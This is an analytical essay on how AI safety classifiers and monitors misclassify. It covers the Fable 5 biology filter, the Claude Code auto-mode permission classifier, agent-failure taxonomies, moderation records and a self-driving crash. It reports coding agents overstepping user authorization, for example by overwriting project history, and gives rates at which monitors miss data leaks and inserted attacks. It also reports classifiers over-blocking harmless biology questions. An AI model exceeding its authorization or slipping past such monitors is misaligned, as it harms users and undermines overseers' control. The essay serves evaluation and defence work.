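Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it instead. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry because it wanted to release the model quickly and didn't yet have a more precise classifier.

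Many of the unnecessary diversions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Under decision theory, a low threshold for blocking makes sense when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The same tradeoff appeared in late June, when Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier to block one more behavior and it began to flag harmless coding more often.

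At launch, fewer than 5 percent of sessions included a diversion of any kind, but that average includes many people who never ask about biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from that period, put 120 questions from the MMLU exams to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. It blocked more questions in high-school biology than in virology, but with 15 questions each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

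In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In the company's own testing, biology diversions fell by about 85 percent across its products. Users should now see far fewer diversions when they ask about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

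Anthropic published no miss rate for either version of the classifier. It wrote only that the new one "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, meaning research with both beneficial and dangerous applications. The drop in alarms would look much the same whether or not the new classifier had started to let harmful requests through, as with the retrained message monitor in the first section.

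Anthropic describes two changes. The boundary moved so that the classifier allows more of the safety margin, and the classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Only better discrimination can reduce false alarms without adding misses, but the 85 percent figure combines both changes. The 2025 experiment with harmless lists avoided this problem by holding both classifiers to the same limit on false positives. In theory, detailed examples of benign biology should help a classifier discriminate, so better discrimination probably accounts for some of the improvement. Anthropic could measure how much by comparing the two versions' misses at the same number of diversions.

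Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, reports on both missed detections and false alarms for the model's cybersecurity classifiers. The classifiers got the maximum score on a test of harmful requests. They also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's had, though more than those of another Claude model, Opus 5. The defensive examples came from real traffic that a language model had graded as purely defensive. Measuring both kinds of error gives better evidence than a fall in alarms alone, but a maximum score can't show whether the classifiers got worse on harder cases. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

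### Block rules and exceptions in a coding agent

Claude Code is an agent that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each risky step, and users accepted 93 percent of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier, itself a language model, makes the decision. Auto mode allows routine actions such as reading files without a check. For the rest, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, then works through its instructions in order:

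1. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review on shared systems.
2. It checks the "allow exceptions", which apply when an action matches a block rule but is benign.
3. It considers whether the user authorized the action.
4. It allows or blocks the action.

Installing a software package, for example, runs code from outside, but an exception covers packages the project already lists. Other exceptions cover standard login procedures and uploading work to the session's own branch, a separate copy of the code.

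An action that matches no block rule gets the null answer and goes ahead. An exception gives the null answer to an action that does match a block rule, so it works like a hard negative written as a rule instead of collected as a training example. An exception worded too broadly would also let harmful actions through, and Anthropic keeps the default list of exceptions narrow.

### What the second review changed

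The classifier reviews each action up to twice. In the first review, it outputs yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons step by step in a second review before deciding. Anthropic tested both reviews on real actions from its employees' sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data. The 52 overstepping actions are real cases in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorized.

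| Stage | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 overstepping actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both reviews | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second review can clear an action but can't add an alarm, so it can only increase misses. But it cleared false alarms at a much higher rate than real problems. If nearly all the 10,000 actions were harmless, it cleared about 810 of 850 false alarms, or 95 percent. Of the actions the first review had correctly caught, it cleared only about 11 percent of the overstepping actions and 4 percent of the data leaks. Clearing flagged actions at random at the same rate would have lost 95 percent of those. The table doesn't show whether the first review alone, with a less cautious cutoff, would have done as well.

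If 10 in 10,000 actions overstep, the second review causes about one additional miss and prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions. It is therefore worthwhile if a miss is less than roughly 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode returns control to the user. At a false positive rate of 8.5 percent, an agent would reach twenty denials after about 235 harmless actions, which would defeat the purpose of auto mode. Still, deleting a company's production database could easily be worse than 780 retries, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

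The miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. Seventeen percent of 52 is 9 actions, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of 9 to 30 percent. The interval for the false positive rate is about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Anthropic would need roughly 220 overstepping actions to estimate the miss rate to within 5 points either way. The first review's 6.6 percent isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Its interval, about 2 to 17 percent, overlaps the interval for the 17 percent rate, but the second review did raise the miss rate, since it can only add misses.

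These figures don't isolate the effect of the allow exceptions. Both reviews use the same rules and exceptions and differ only in the final instruction, so the change from one row to the next comes from the second review. The exceptions may still have contributed, because a classifier that answers without reasoning may notice that a block rule matches and overlook the exception. Some of the 810 cleared actions could be cases where reasoning led the classifier to apply an exception properly. Anthropic could measure this by running the same actions through the classifier without the exceptions.

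In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The exceptions therefore probably didn't cause most of the misses.

### Later tests of the same classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports several measurements, including one from a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. A research vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

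Apollo Research also tested auto mode with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The added context may explain the improvement, but Anthropic published no new false positive rate, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more harmless actions. Anthropic also published no new result for the 52 overstepping actions.

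*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. The agent took 253 actions, and the paper reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous ones, including those it allowed without consulting the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones.

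| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands inserted into testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overstepping actions that somebody noticed | 52 | 17% |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 91 | 70% |

The rows cover different versions of the classifier, but the difficulty of the cases probably explains most of the variation between them. The last row is the most open to dispute, because a language model labeled the actions, with some human checking, and people can reasonably disagree about what an ambiguous request permits. No row gives the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

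Real sessions provide some indirect evidence on how auto mode compares with manual approval. A language model graded the harm in sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. The comparison leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

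Alarms on real traffic need checking before they count as successes. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include a denial, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a false positive rate of 0.4 percent per action would produce about the same figure in sessions of 26 harmless actions.

### A monitor that withholds answers

A reject option can also screen an agent's finished answers. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withholds an answer if two of the agent's tool calls fail or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools were simulated, so the results don't come from real traffic. Simulating them also allowed Gurram to check the answers that the monitor let through.

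With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld 33.5 percent of 600 answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 percent. Withheld answers don't count as wrong, so withholding answers at random would also have lowered the figure. If *w* is the original share of wrong answers and *a* is the share withheld, random withholding gives

$$w(1-a) = 0.558 \times 0.665 = 0.371$$

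About 19 of the 23 points therefore came from answering fewer questions, and only 4 from withholding the right ones. Of the 139 answers withheld by the rule about failed calls, 85 percent were wrong when the agent ran without the monitor, compared with 56 percent overall. For the 62 answers withheld by the rule about numbers, the share was only 24 percent, partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

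Even the 4 points depended on a crude scoring method that looked for words from a reference text in the answer. Gurram then built a stricter checker that compares the agent's calls and reported values with the correct ones. The monitor withheld 186 answers that could be checked, and 100 of these were wrong in the run without the monitor. Withholding the same number at random would be expected to catch 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall comes from variation between runs, but Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduces hallucination in every model that calls tools.

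The monitor also missed silent errors, in which a tool call succeeds with valid but wrong details. For example, if an agent asks for the weather in Manchester when the user wanted London, the call succeeds and the temperature in the answer comes from a tool. Gurram planted such errors in 374 tasks. The rule about failed calls fired on 3.2 percent of them, compared with 3.5 percent of the same tasks without the planted error. Across seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 26 to 71 percent when such a call ran normally.

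A drop in alarms can be a poor indicator of a drop in errors. When Gurram gave the agent a description of the details each tool expects, most failed calls disappeared and the rule fired on only 2.7 percent of tasks. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy improved too, but in a rerun it still got about 45 percent of the tasks wrong.

### Estimating the misses

Operators can measure a monitor's false alarm rate well from deployment data. They review the alarms, count the false ones and divide by the total traffic, which is nearly all harmless. The miss rate is harder to measure because operators would have to count the harmful cases in the null category, which look like the rest of the traffic the monitor passed.

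A test set with known answers lets researchers count a monitor's misses, but only for the kinds of misbehavior included in the set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, paired 1,505 examples of misbehavior by AI systems with 1,505 harmless responses to the same requests. They tested 22 language models as monitors and found that those with fewer misses generally raised more false alarms. Training a small model on kinds of misbehavior that are easy to generate mainly improved its detection of similar kinds.

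An operator could instead test the monitor on cases that people noticed, which is how Anthropic collected its 52 overstepping actions. An employee had denied each of them at the time, or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The experiment with paid testers gives an idea of the bias this can cause, because there the researchers knew about every dangerous command:

| Dangerous commands | Number | Missed by auto mode | Miss rate |
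|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the tester | 143 | 6 | 4% |
| Approved by the tester | 910 | 110 | 12% |
| All | 1,053 | 116 | 11% |

If auto mode were judged only on the commands that people stopped, its miss rate would appear to be 4 percent instead of the actual 11 percent, because the commands that people overlooked were also harder for the classifier to catch. The same bias may affect the 52 overstepping actions. If so, the true miss rate is above 17 percent, but the testers' situation was too different to estimate by how much. The interval from 9 to 30 percent accounts only for random sampling error, not this bias.

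The most direct check is to read a random sample of what the monitor passed. If a sample of *n* cases contains no harmful ones, the harmful share of everything that passed is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/*n*. Suppose a monitor catches 900 harmful actions and passes a million others. Reviewers read 3,000 of the passed actions and find none harmful. Up to 1,000 of the million could still be harmful, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 53 percent. If they read 30,000 and find none, the upper limit falls to 10 percent.

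These limits assume that the reviewers recognize every harmful action they read. The paid testers, who were approving requests in the middle of other work, stopped fewer than one in seven harmful actions. If the reviewers did no better, the sample of 30,000 would be consistent with up to about 740 misses instead of 100, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be 45 percent.

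## Audits of what collects in the "other" category

Auditors can estimate how much a monitor missed by reading a sample of what it passed. Sorting the cases in "other" can also show why they ended up there. The list of categories may not cover a case, the record may contain too little evidence to classify it, or the labeler may have chosen "other" to save effort. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a count of "other" cases doesn't distinguish them.

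### Failed agent runs that fit no label

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that warns when an AI agent is likely to fail its task. To study how agents fail, they had AI reviewers check 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks, for five kinds of problems.

| Category | What a reviewer had to find | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated unsuccessful repair | At least two attempts at a fix, after which the problem remained | 119 |
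| Unincorporated feedback | An explicit correction, after which the agent repeated the mistake at least twice | 13 |
| Repeated tool misuse | At least two invalid calls that a tool rejected | 23 |
| Partial progress | A successful fix, with another necessary condition still unmet | 113 |
| Unresolved exit | The agent finished, gave up or handed over with a specific problem unsolved | 160 |

A run could have several labels. 224 runs (45 percent) fitted at least one category, and 129 (26 percent) showed only other problems. The reviewers could not assess the remaining 147 (29 percent) because the records contained too little evidence.

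The list covered 63 percent of the 353 runs that the reviewers could assess. With a single "other" label, 276 runs would have ended up there, and the list would have seemed to miss more than half of all failures. More than half of those 276 runs lacked evidence, so no new category would help with them.

The list also fitted some benchmarks better than others. Huang and colleagues give the number of runs in each category for each benchmark, but a run can belong to more than one category, so these counts give only a range for how many runs fitted the list.

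| Benchmark | Not assessable | Assessable | Fitted at least one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 24 | 101 | 90 to 101 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 23 | 102 | 20 to 58 |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 87 | 38 | 9 to 25 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 13 | 112 | 51 to 91 |

The five categories cover nearly all the assessable customer-service failures but at most 57 percent of the command-line failures. A team that checked only customer-service runs would think the list was almost complete. The paper gives only a total for the 129 runs with other problems, so readers cannot tell which categories are missing.

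The reviewers had to quote evidence for each label, and the team checked all 1,128 quotations against the records. A second AI agent re-examined only 14 cases, so the quotations are more certain than the judgments based on them. A labeled problem also did not necessarily cause the failure. In 16 of the 23 runs with repeated tool misuse, the agent later recovered from it.

The monitor learned only from whether past runs succeeded or failed, not from these categories, so it can flag a failure that fits none of them. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent of successful runs, it detected between 56 and 93 percent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Comparing its detection rates on the 224 runs that fitted the list and the 129 that didn't would show whether failures outside the list are also harder to detect.

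Huang and colleagues also looked for problems in runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. "Success" is a null category when looking for failures, because people don't normally re-examine those runs. The team wrote five rules for a simulated shop, such as "refund only to the original payment method or the owner's gift card", and checked 359 runs against them. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 (8 percent) broke at least one rule, compared with 19 of the 94 failed runs (20 percent). The shop's software apparently rejected the offending step in 16 of the 21, but it allowed the violation in the other five.

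The team derived the rules from failed runs, so problems that occur only in successful runs would not be on the list. The 8 percent is therefore a minimum for rule-breaking in general. The check took little human effort, because a program could compare every run with the rules and people had to confirm only the violations it flagged.

### Asking for a name

A labeler who chooses "other" could also be asked to describe the case. The annotators of Aegis 2.0 wrote such descriptions, which became new harm categories. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar instruction to a language model. Its system examines a failed agent run, finds the first error from which the agent never recovered, and assigns it to one of nine categories. A tenth option, "Inconclusive (use sparingly)", is for errors that clearly fit none of the nine. If the model picks it, the model must write its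 own category name.

Reviewers can group such names and look for a pattern, which they can't do with blank "inconclusive" answers. However, the paper also describes "inconclusive" as the answer for runs where the judge can't identify a well-supported critical error, and in those runs the judge has no sensible name to write. The option thus covers both a missing category and missing evidence, which Huang's reviewers counted separately.

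The words "use sparingly" probably also push the judge towards the nine listed categories. Barke and colleagues found that a judge with only the written checklist used one of them, "instruction or plan adherence failure", as a catch-all. They then added a log of the rules that each step had broken. The table compares the two versions on 39 failed customer-service runs, with the judge's accuracy averaged over three attempts.

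| Category chosen by people | Runs | Judge correct, checklist only | Judge correct, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request lacked information | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| Failure to follow instructions or the plan | 8 | 75% | 67% |
| Misread output from a tool | 8 | 67% | 100% |
| Plan did not match the user's intent | 6 | 6% | 61% |
| Requested action not supported | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Invented information | 1 | 0% | 0% |
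| System failure | 1 | 0% | 67% |

With better evidence, the judge attributed fewer failures to disobedience and identified more of the real causes. But it never identified the most common one, a request that lacked necessary information. The wrong labels were all specific, so reading only the "inconclusive" answers would not have revealed this. An audit of a null or catch-all category should therefore also sample the listed categories, especially any that seem suspiciously large.

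Barke's group also tested its list on new data. After the nine categories were fixed, people applied them to 45 failed runs from other collections, and the published percentages account for 44 of the 45. Each critical error had to receive exactly one label, so the annotators may have forced some matches, which weakens this evidence. In another test, the system labeled 1,022 runs from an older collection of failures. It gave 7.6 percent of them, about 78 runs, a category that the older list lacks, such as "system failure". This suggests a gap in the older list, but the figure is rough because the system agreed with people on the category only about half to two thirds of the time.

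### Turning leftovers into categories

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used leftovers to build their list in the first place. They studied 3,211 debates in which several language models discussed a question and settled on a wrong answer. A language model described the problems in each debate with short tags. The team then processed the tags in stages:

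1. A model assigned each tag to one of six broad categories, or marked it "unmapped" if none fitted naturally.
2. A program grouped the unmapped tags by similarity of meaning.
3. Another model reviewed each group. It could match the group to an existing label, propose a new one, or leave a vague or mixed group unmapped.
4. The team merged overlapping proposals, kept a new label only if several groups supported it, and repeated the process.

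Under the instructions for assigning detailed labels, the model should mark an item unmapped "rather than forcing a poor fit". At the finest level, however, it must choose a listed subtype for every item and may not answer "unmapped", "unknown" or "other". For example, every case of "premature consensus" must go into one of four subtypes. The counts at that level therefore probably include some forced matches, and the broader counts are more reliable.

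To test the finished list, Pitre and colleagues asked people to describe what had gone wrong in 200 of the failed debates before showing them any categories. Of the errors they described, 98.1 percent fitted a broad category and 93.4 percent a detailed one. This is a better test than showing people the list first, because they can notice errors it leaves out. The result still depends on how generously the researchers matched the descriptions to the labels.

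Even a large audit can miss a rare category. In the full collection, "sycophancy" (agreeing with others instead of judging a claim independently) appeared in only one debate. A random sample of 500 debates would have a 16 percent chance of including that debate, and a 57 percent chance of including at least one example of a category with five cases. Pitre's group recovered all its broad categories from samples of 50 debates, but 500 debates yielded only about 95 percent of the detailed labels. For a safety monitor, the rarest harms may be the most serious, so a small audit that finds nothing new is only mildly reassuring.

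### The null rate as a signal

*ATLAS* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of revision for a different task, sorting software projects on GitHub into a tree of categories. At each branch, one language model reads a sample of 80 projects and proposes categories. A second model then assigns every project to a category, or answers "null" if none fits, and gives a confidence score.

Lu and colleagues interpret the two kinds of uncertainty differently. They take a null answer as a sign that a category is missing, and a low-confidence answer as a sign that the definitions overlap or are vague. If $B$ is a batch of projects, $D$ is the current set of categories and $f(x, D)$ is the category given to project $x$, the null rate is

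$$r = \frac{\text{number of projects } x \text{ in } B \text{ with } f(x, D) = \text{null}}{\text{number of projects in } B}$$

Any null rate above zero triggers a revision. In a large group, the program doesn't wait for the end but stops classifying as soon as the running rate passes a limit. The first model then tries the lightest remedy likely to work:

1. It adds categories, and the second model reclassifies only the projects left over.
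2. If the null rate doesn't fall, it rewrites the definitions.
3. If that fails too, it replaces the whole basis for dividing the projects, for example by sorting them by purpose instead of by type, and everything has to be classified again.

The program blocks the third remedy (discarding the scheme) while the null rate is below one half. If 12 of 100 projects fit no category, the null rate is 0.12, so the program adds a category and keeps the scheme, which works for the other 88. After a set number of revisions, any projects that still fit no category can go to a person.

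In a test on 2,001 projects with no human help, the revisions cut the number that stopped short of a final category from 296, or about 15 percent, to 2. Most of the 296 had apparently still received a broad category higher up the tree. A language model judged that 91.4 percent of projects belonged in their final category, up from 90.2 percent without the revisions. Forcing matches to empty the null category should have lowered this share, so most of the new placements were probably sound. The overall quality score rose only from 81.4 to 83.1.

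The same study shows why the null rate needs a second measure alongside it. The table compares five ways to build the tree. Coverage measures how fully the categories take in the projects, so a high score means few projects are left over.

| How the tree was built | Coverage | Projects that belonged in their category |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, with revisions | 99.8% | 91.4% |
| From GitHub's own topic tags | 100% | 88.9% |
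| By clustering similar descriptions | 100% | 76.5% |
| In one step, from a sample of projects | 87.7% | 73.9% |
| By a model that saw no projects | 94.8% | 43.1% |

The tree built by the model that saw no projects had the clearest and most distinct categories of the five. Nearly all the projects went into one of its categories, but more than half of them went into the wrong one. A team that looked only at leftover projects would rank this tree above the one built in a single step, which put projects in the right category far more often.

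A monitor can't use the ATLAS rule directly. Every software project has some purpose, so each null answer points to a fault in the categories, and the right null rate is zero. For a fraud monitor, the right null rate may be 99.9 percent. Revising the monitor's categories until nothing was left over would create harm categories for harmless content, such as recipes.

The rule makes more sense for a catch-all category. If 30 of a monitor's 100 confirmed alarms are labeled "other harmful", the list of categories is probably missing something, and grouping similar alarms among those 30 could show what. A change in the null rate over time may also be worth investigating, since a new kind of traffic could cause it. But harmful messages are so rare that the null rate would hardly change even if twice as many of them ended up in the null category.

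Using low confidence to find vague definitions transfers less well, because a model that is confident in its wrong answers, as the video models were, would flag few of the cases that most need a better definition.

### Vague reasons for removing posts

Content moderation is a much larger example, in which people and companies choose the labels. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give a reason each time they remove or restrict something a user posted, and a public database collects these records. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analyzed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024.

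Each record had to state the type of content and name one of 14 reasons, and platforms could add a more specific keyword from a list of 55. On each of five platforms, the most common reason was "scope of platform service", which means that the content doesn't belong on the platform. Those five filed 82 percent of the records, but the most common reason on a platform may not account for most of its removals.

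| Platform | Records (millions) | Most common reason | Records with a keyword | Content type "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 | Scope of service | None | 1.3% |
| Facebook | 79.1 | Scope of service | None | Over 55% |
| Pinterest | 60.3 | Sexual content | 88%, mostly "adult sexual material" | 100% |
| YouTube | 19.3 | Scope of service | 83%, all of them "other" | 93.9% |
| Instagram | 8.1 | Scope of service | None | Over 55% |
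| Snapchat | 1.1 | Mix of scope, sexual content and scams | 11%, mostly "sexual abuse material" | 24% |
| X | 0.5 | Sexual content | 100%, of which 43% "other" | Almost none |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 | Scope of service | None | 100% |

"Scope of platform service" includes age-restricted material, posts that break language or regional requirements, banned goods and nudity, so a record with this label could concern a nude photograph or a post in the wrong language. Nudity also overlaps with "pornography and sexualized content", which is a separate reason. The definitions are vague, in the terms Lu's group uses, and adding categories would not fix that. Pinterest may have reported more sexual content than Facebook because it removed more, or because the two companies filed similar pictures under different reasons.

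Platforms used "other" for several reasons. On Facebook and Instagram, every "other" content type was an account, because the official list included text, images and videos but not accounts. Adding that one category would have removed most of the "other" entries. YouTube explained that it had not finished matching its own rules to the official keywords. Snapchat labeled some posts "other" because they combined several media, although the database allowed platforms to list more than one type. Researchers could work much of this out only because platforms had to describe "other" content in their own words.

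A specific label can be less informative than "other". X labelled 99.8 percent of the content it moderated as synthetic media, a type meant for things like AI-generated images. This is hard to believe, because people on X mostly write short posts. Yet an audit that judged the records by how rarely "other" was used would rate X's content types the best. X also filed only about 466,000 records, while its own transparency report listed more than 2 million moderation actions for the same period (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale?*).

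Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million records from the same eight platforms over four months. They found that 99 percent of decisions applied across the whole EU or the wider European Economic Area. They couldn't determine which types of content platforms restricted only in particular countries, because the records were not detailed enough. No platform stated the language of the content, so they also couldn't examine whether automated moderation worked differently across languages.

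They also point out that the stated grounds give little information about what happened and that the records don't link to the post itself. Outsiders therefore can't reopen a vague case and classify it properly, as Huang's reviewers could with their agent runs. A company that runs a safety monitor can avoid this problem by storing the original input with each label, or at least with a sample of them.

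Both studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may report differently now. Incentives also limit the comparison with an automated classifier. A platform may prefer a vague reason because it is easier to give or harder to dispute. A classifier has no such motive, but its developers may like a category that keeps the number of reported harms low.

### Residual categories in medicine

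Some death certificates give a vague cause such as "ill-defined" or "heart failure". Many different diseases end in heart failure, so a health ministry can learn little from the label about what to prevent. Epidemiologists call these garbage codes, and before comparing countries they often reassign the deaths to more likely underlying causes. Reassignment shrinks the leftover category in the statistics but adds no new information about any particular death.

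Psychiatrists shrank a residual category by changing the definitions around it. Before 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual had a residual diagnosis, "eating disorder not otherwise specified", for patients who did not meet the full criteria for anorexia or bulimia. The 2013 edition made binge-eating disorder a separate diagnosis, dropped the requirement that women with anorexia had stopped menstruating, and lowered the minimum frequency of binges for bulimia from twice a week to once a week. Each change moves some patients out of the residual group even if their symptoms stay the same. To show that diagnosis improved, researchers would therefore need evidence that the new labels predict how an illness develops or which treatment works, not just a smaller residual group.

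A team can also shrink an automated classifier's "other" category by adding named categories or loosening the definitions of existing ones. It should then test whether the classifier catches more harm or sends cases to the right people.

The 2013 manual also split the remaining cases into two categories. In "other specified" cases, the clinician records why the patient fits no named disorder. In "unspecified" cases, the clinician gives no reason, for instance because an emergency visit provided too little information. Huang's reviewers similarly separated other problems from runs they could not assess. An automated classifier could use the same two labels and send only the "other specified" cases to the people who revise the list of categories.

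Residual diagnoses are catch-all categories because a clinician has already seen the patient, knows that something is wrong and can offer treatment. These cases are on record and can be counted. With a monitor's null category, a team has to find the harmful messages before it can sort them into new categories.

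## Crash investigations of two self-driving cars

A monitor can assign a harmful message to its null category without anyone noticing. But when a self-driving car misjudges a person, it may crash, and its logs record how the software labeled that person in the seconds before. Investigators have reconstructed two such crashes in detail, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023.

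### The "other" label in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software classified what it detected.

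The software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane. If the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

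The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it assumed that the object would stay where it was. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software didn't consider such an object a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. For any object outside that path, "other" therefore worked as a null category, although its name suggests a catch-all category, which would mean that something is there.

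The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only while it kept labeling the person a pedestrian. It never labeled the woman in Tempe a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
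| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, on a collision course |

The car was traveling at about 45 mph for most of this time. It slowed slightly near the end, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

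The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme maneuvers. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. In effect, this was a reject option that referred the case to a person. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been looking down for most of the previous five seconds while her phone streamed a video.

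After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay probably contributed less to the harm than the four seconds before it. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet away when the delay began. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the car would still have collided, but at between 20 and 25 mph, which is much less dangerous.

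### Was the "other" label to blame?

The software recognized the emergency 4.4 seconds after the first detection. It used the label "other" for 1.3 of those seconds and "vehicle" or "bicycle" for 1.9, and it switched between "vehicle" and "other" for the remaining 1.2. It did not produce the right path with any of these labels in that time.

The software's braking limits suggest that the car's last chance to stop without emergency braking came roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software had the woman labeled as a "bicycle", which was a forced match, and expected her to travel along the next lane.

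Removing "other" from the list would probably not have helped. The system would most likely have labeled her "vehicle" throughout the period when the label kept switching. With that label, it had already predicted a path for her in the left lane at 3.9 seconds, so the prediction would have been more stable but still wrong.

Besides mislabeling her, the software was not designed to account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks. A steady "pedestrian" label might still have let it predict a crossing from her speed. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's analysis instead finds that it could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing there.

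The lost history caused problems under every label. Until the final change, 1.2 seconds before impact, the software at first treated her as motionless each time it assigned a new label, even "vehicle" or "bicycle". A person walking at 3 mph covers about 25 feet in 5.6 seconds, or roughly two traffic lanes, so her earlier positions were strong evidence that she was crossing. The "bicycle" label lasted for about a second before it changed, but the predicted path still ran along the left lane. That short history wasn't enough to override the wrong goal the software had assumed for her, though a longer one might have been.

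Treating objects labelled "other" as stationary was a separate mistake. The software had no basis for guessing an unknown object's goal, but that was no reason to assume the object would stay still. The effect was clearest 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the car's lane and her label returned to "other". The software planned to steer around her to the right, which was the direction she was walking. That plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later, and the emergency began.

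"Other" was arguably the most accurate label the software gave her, because it had not determined what she was. The harm came from the software treating an unknown object as stationary.

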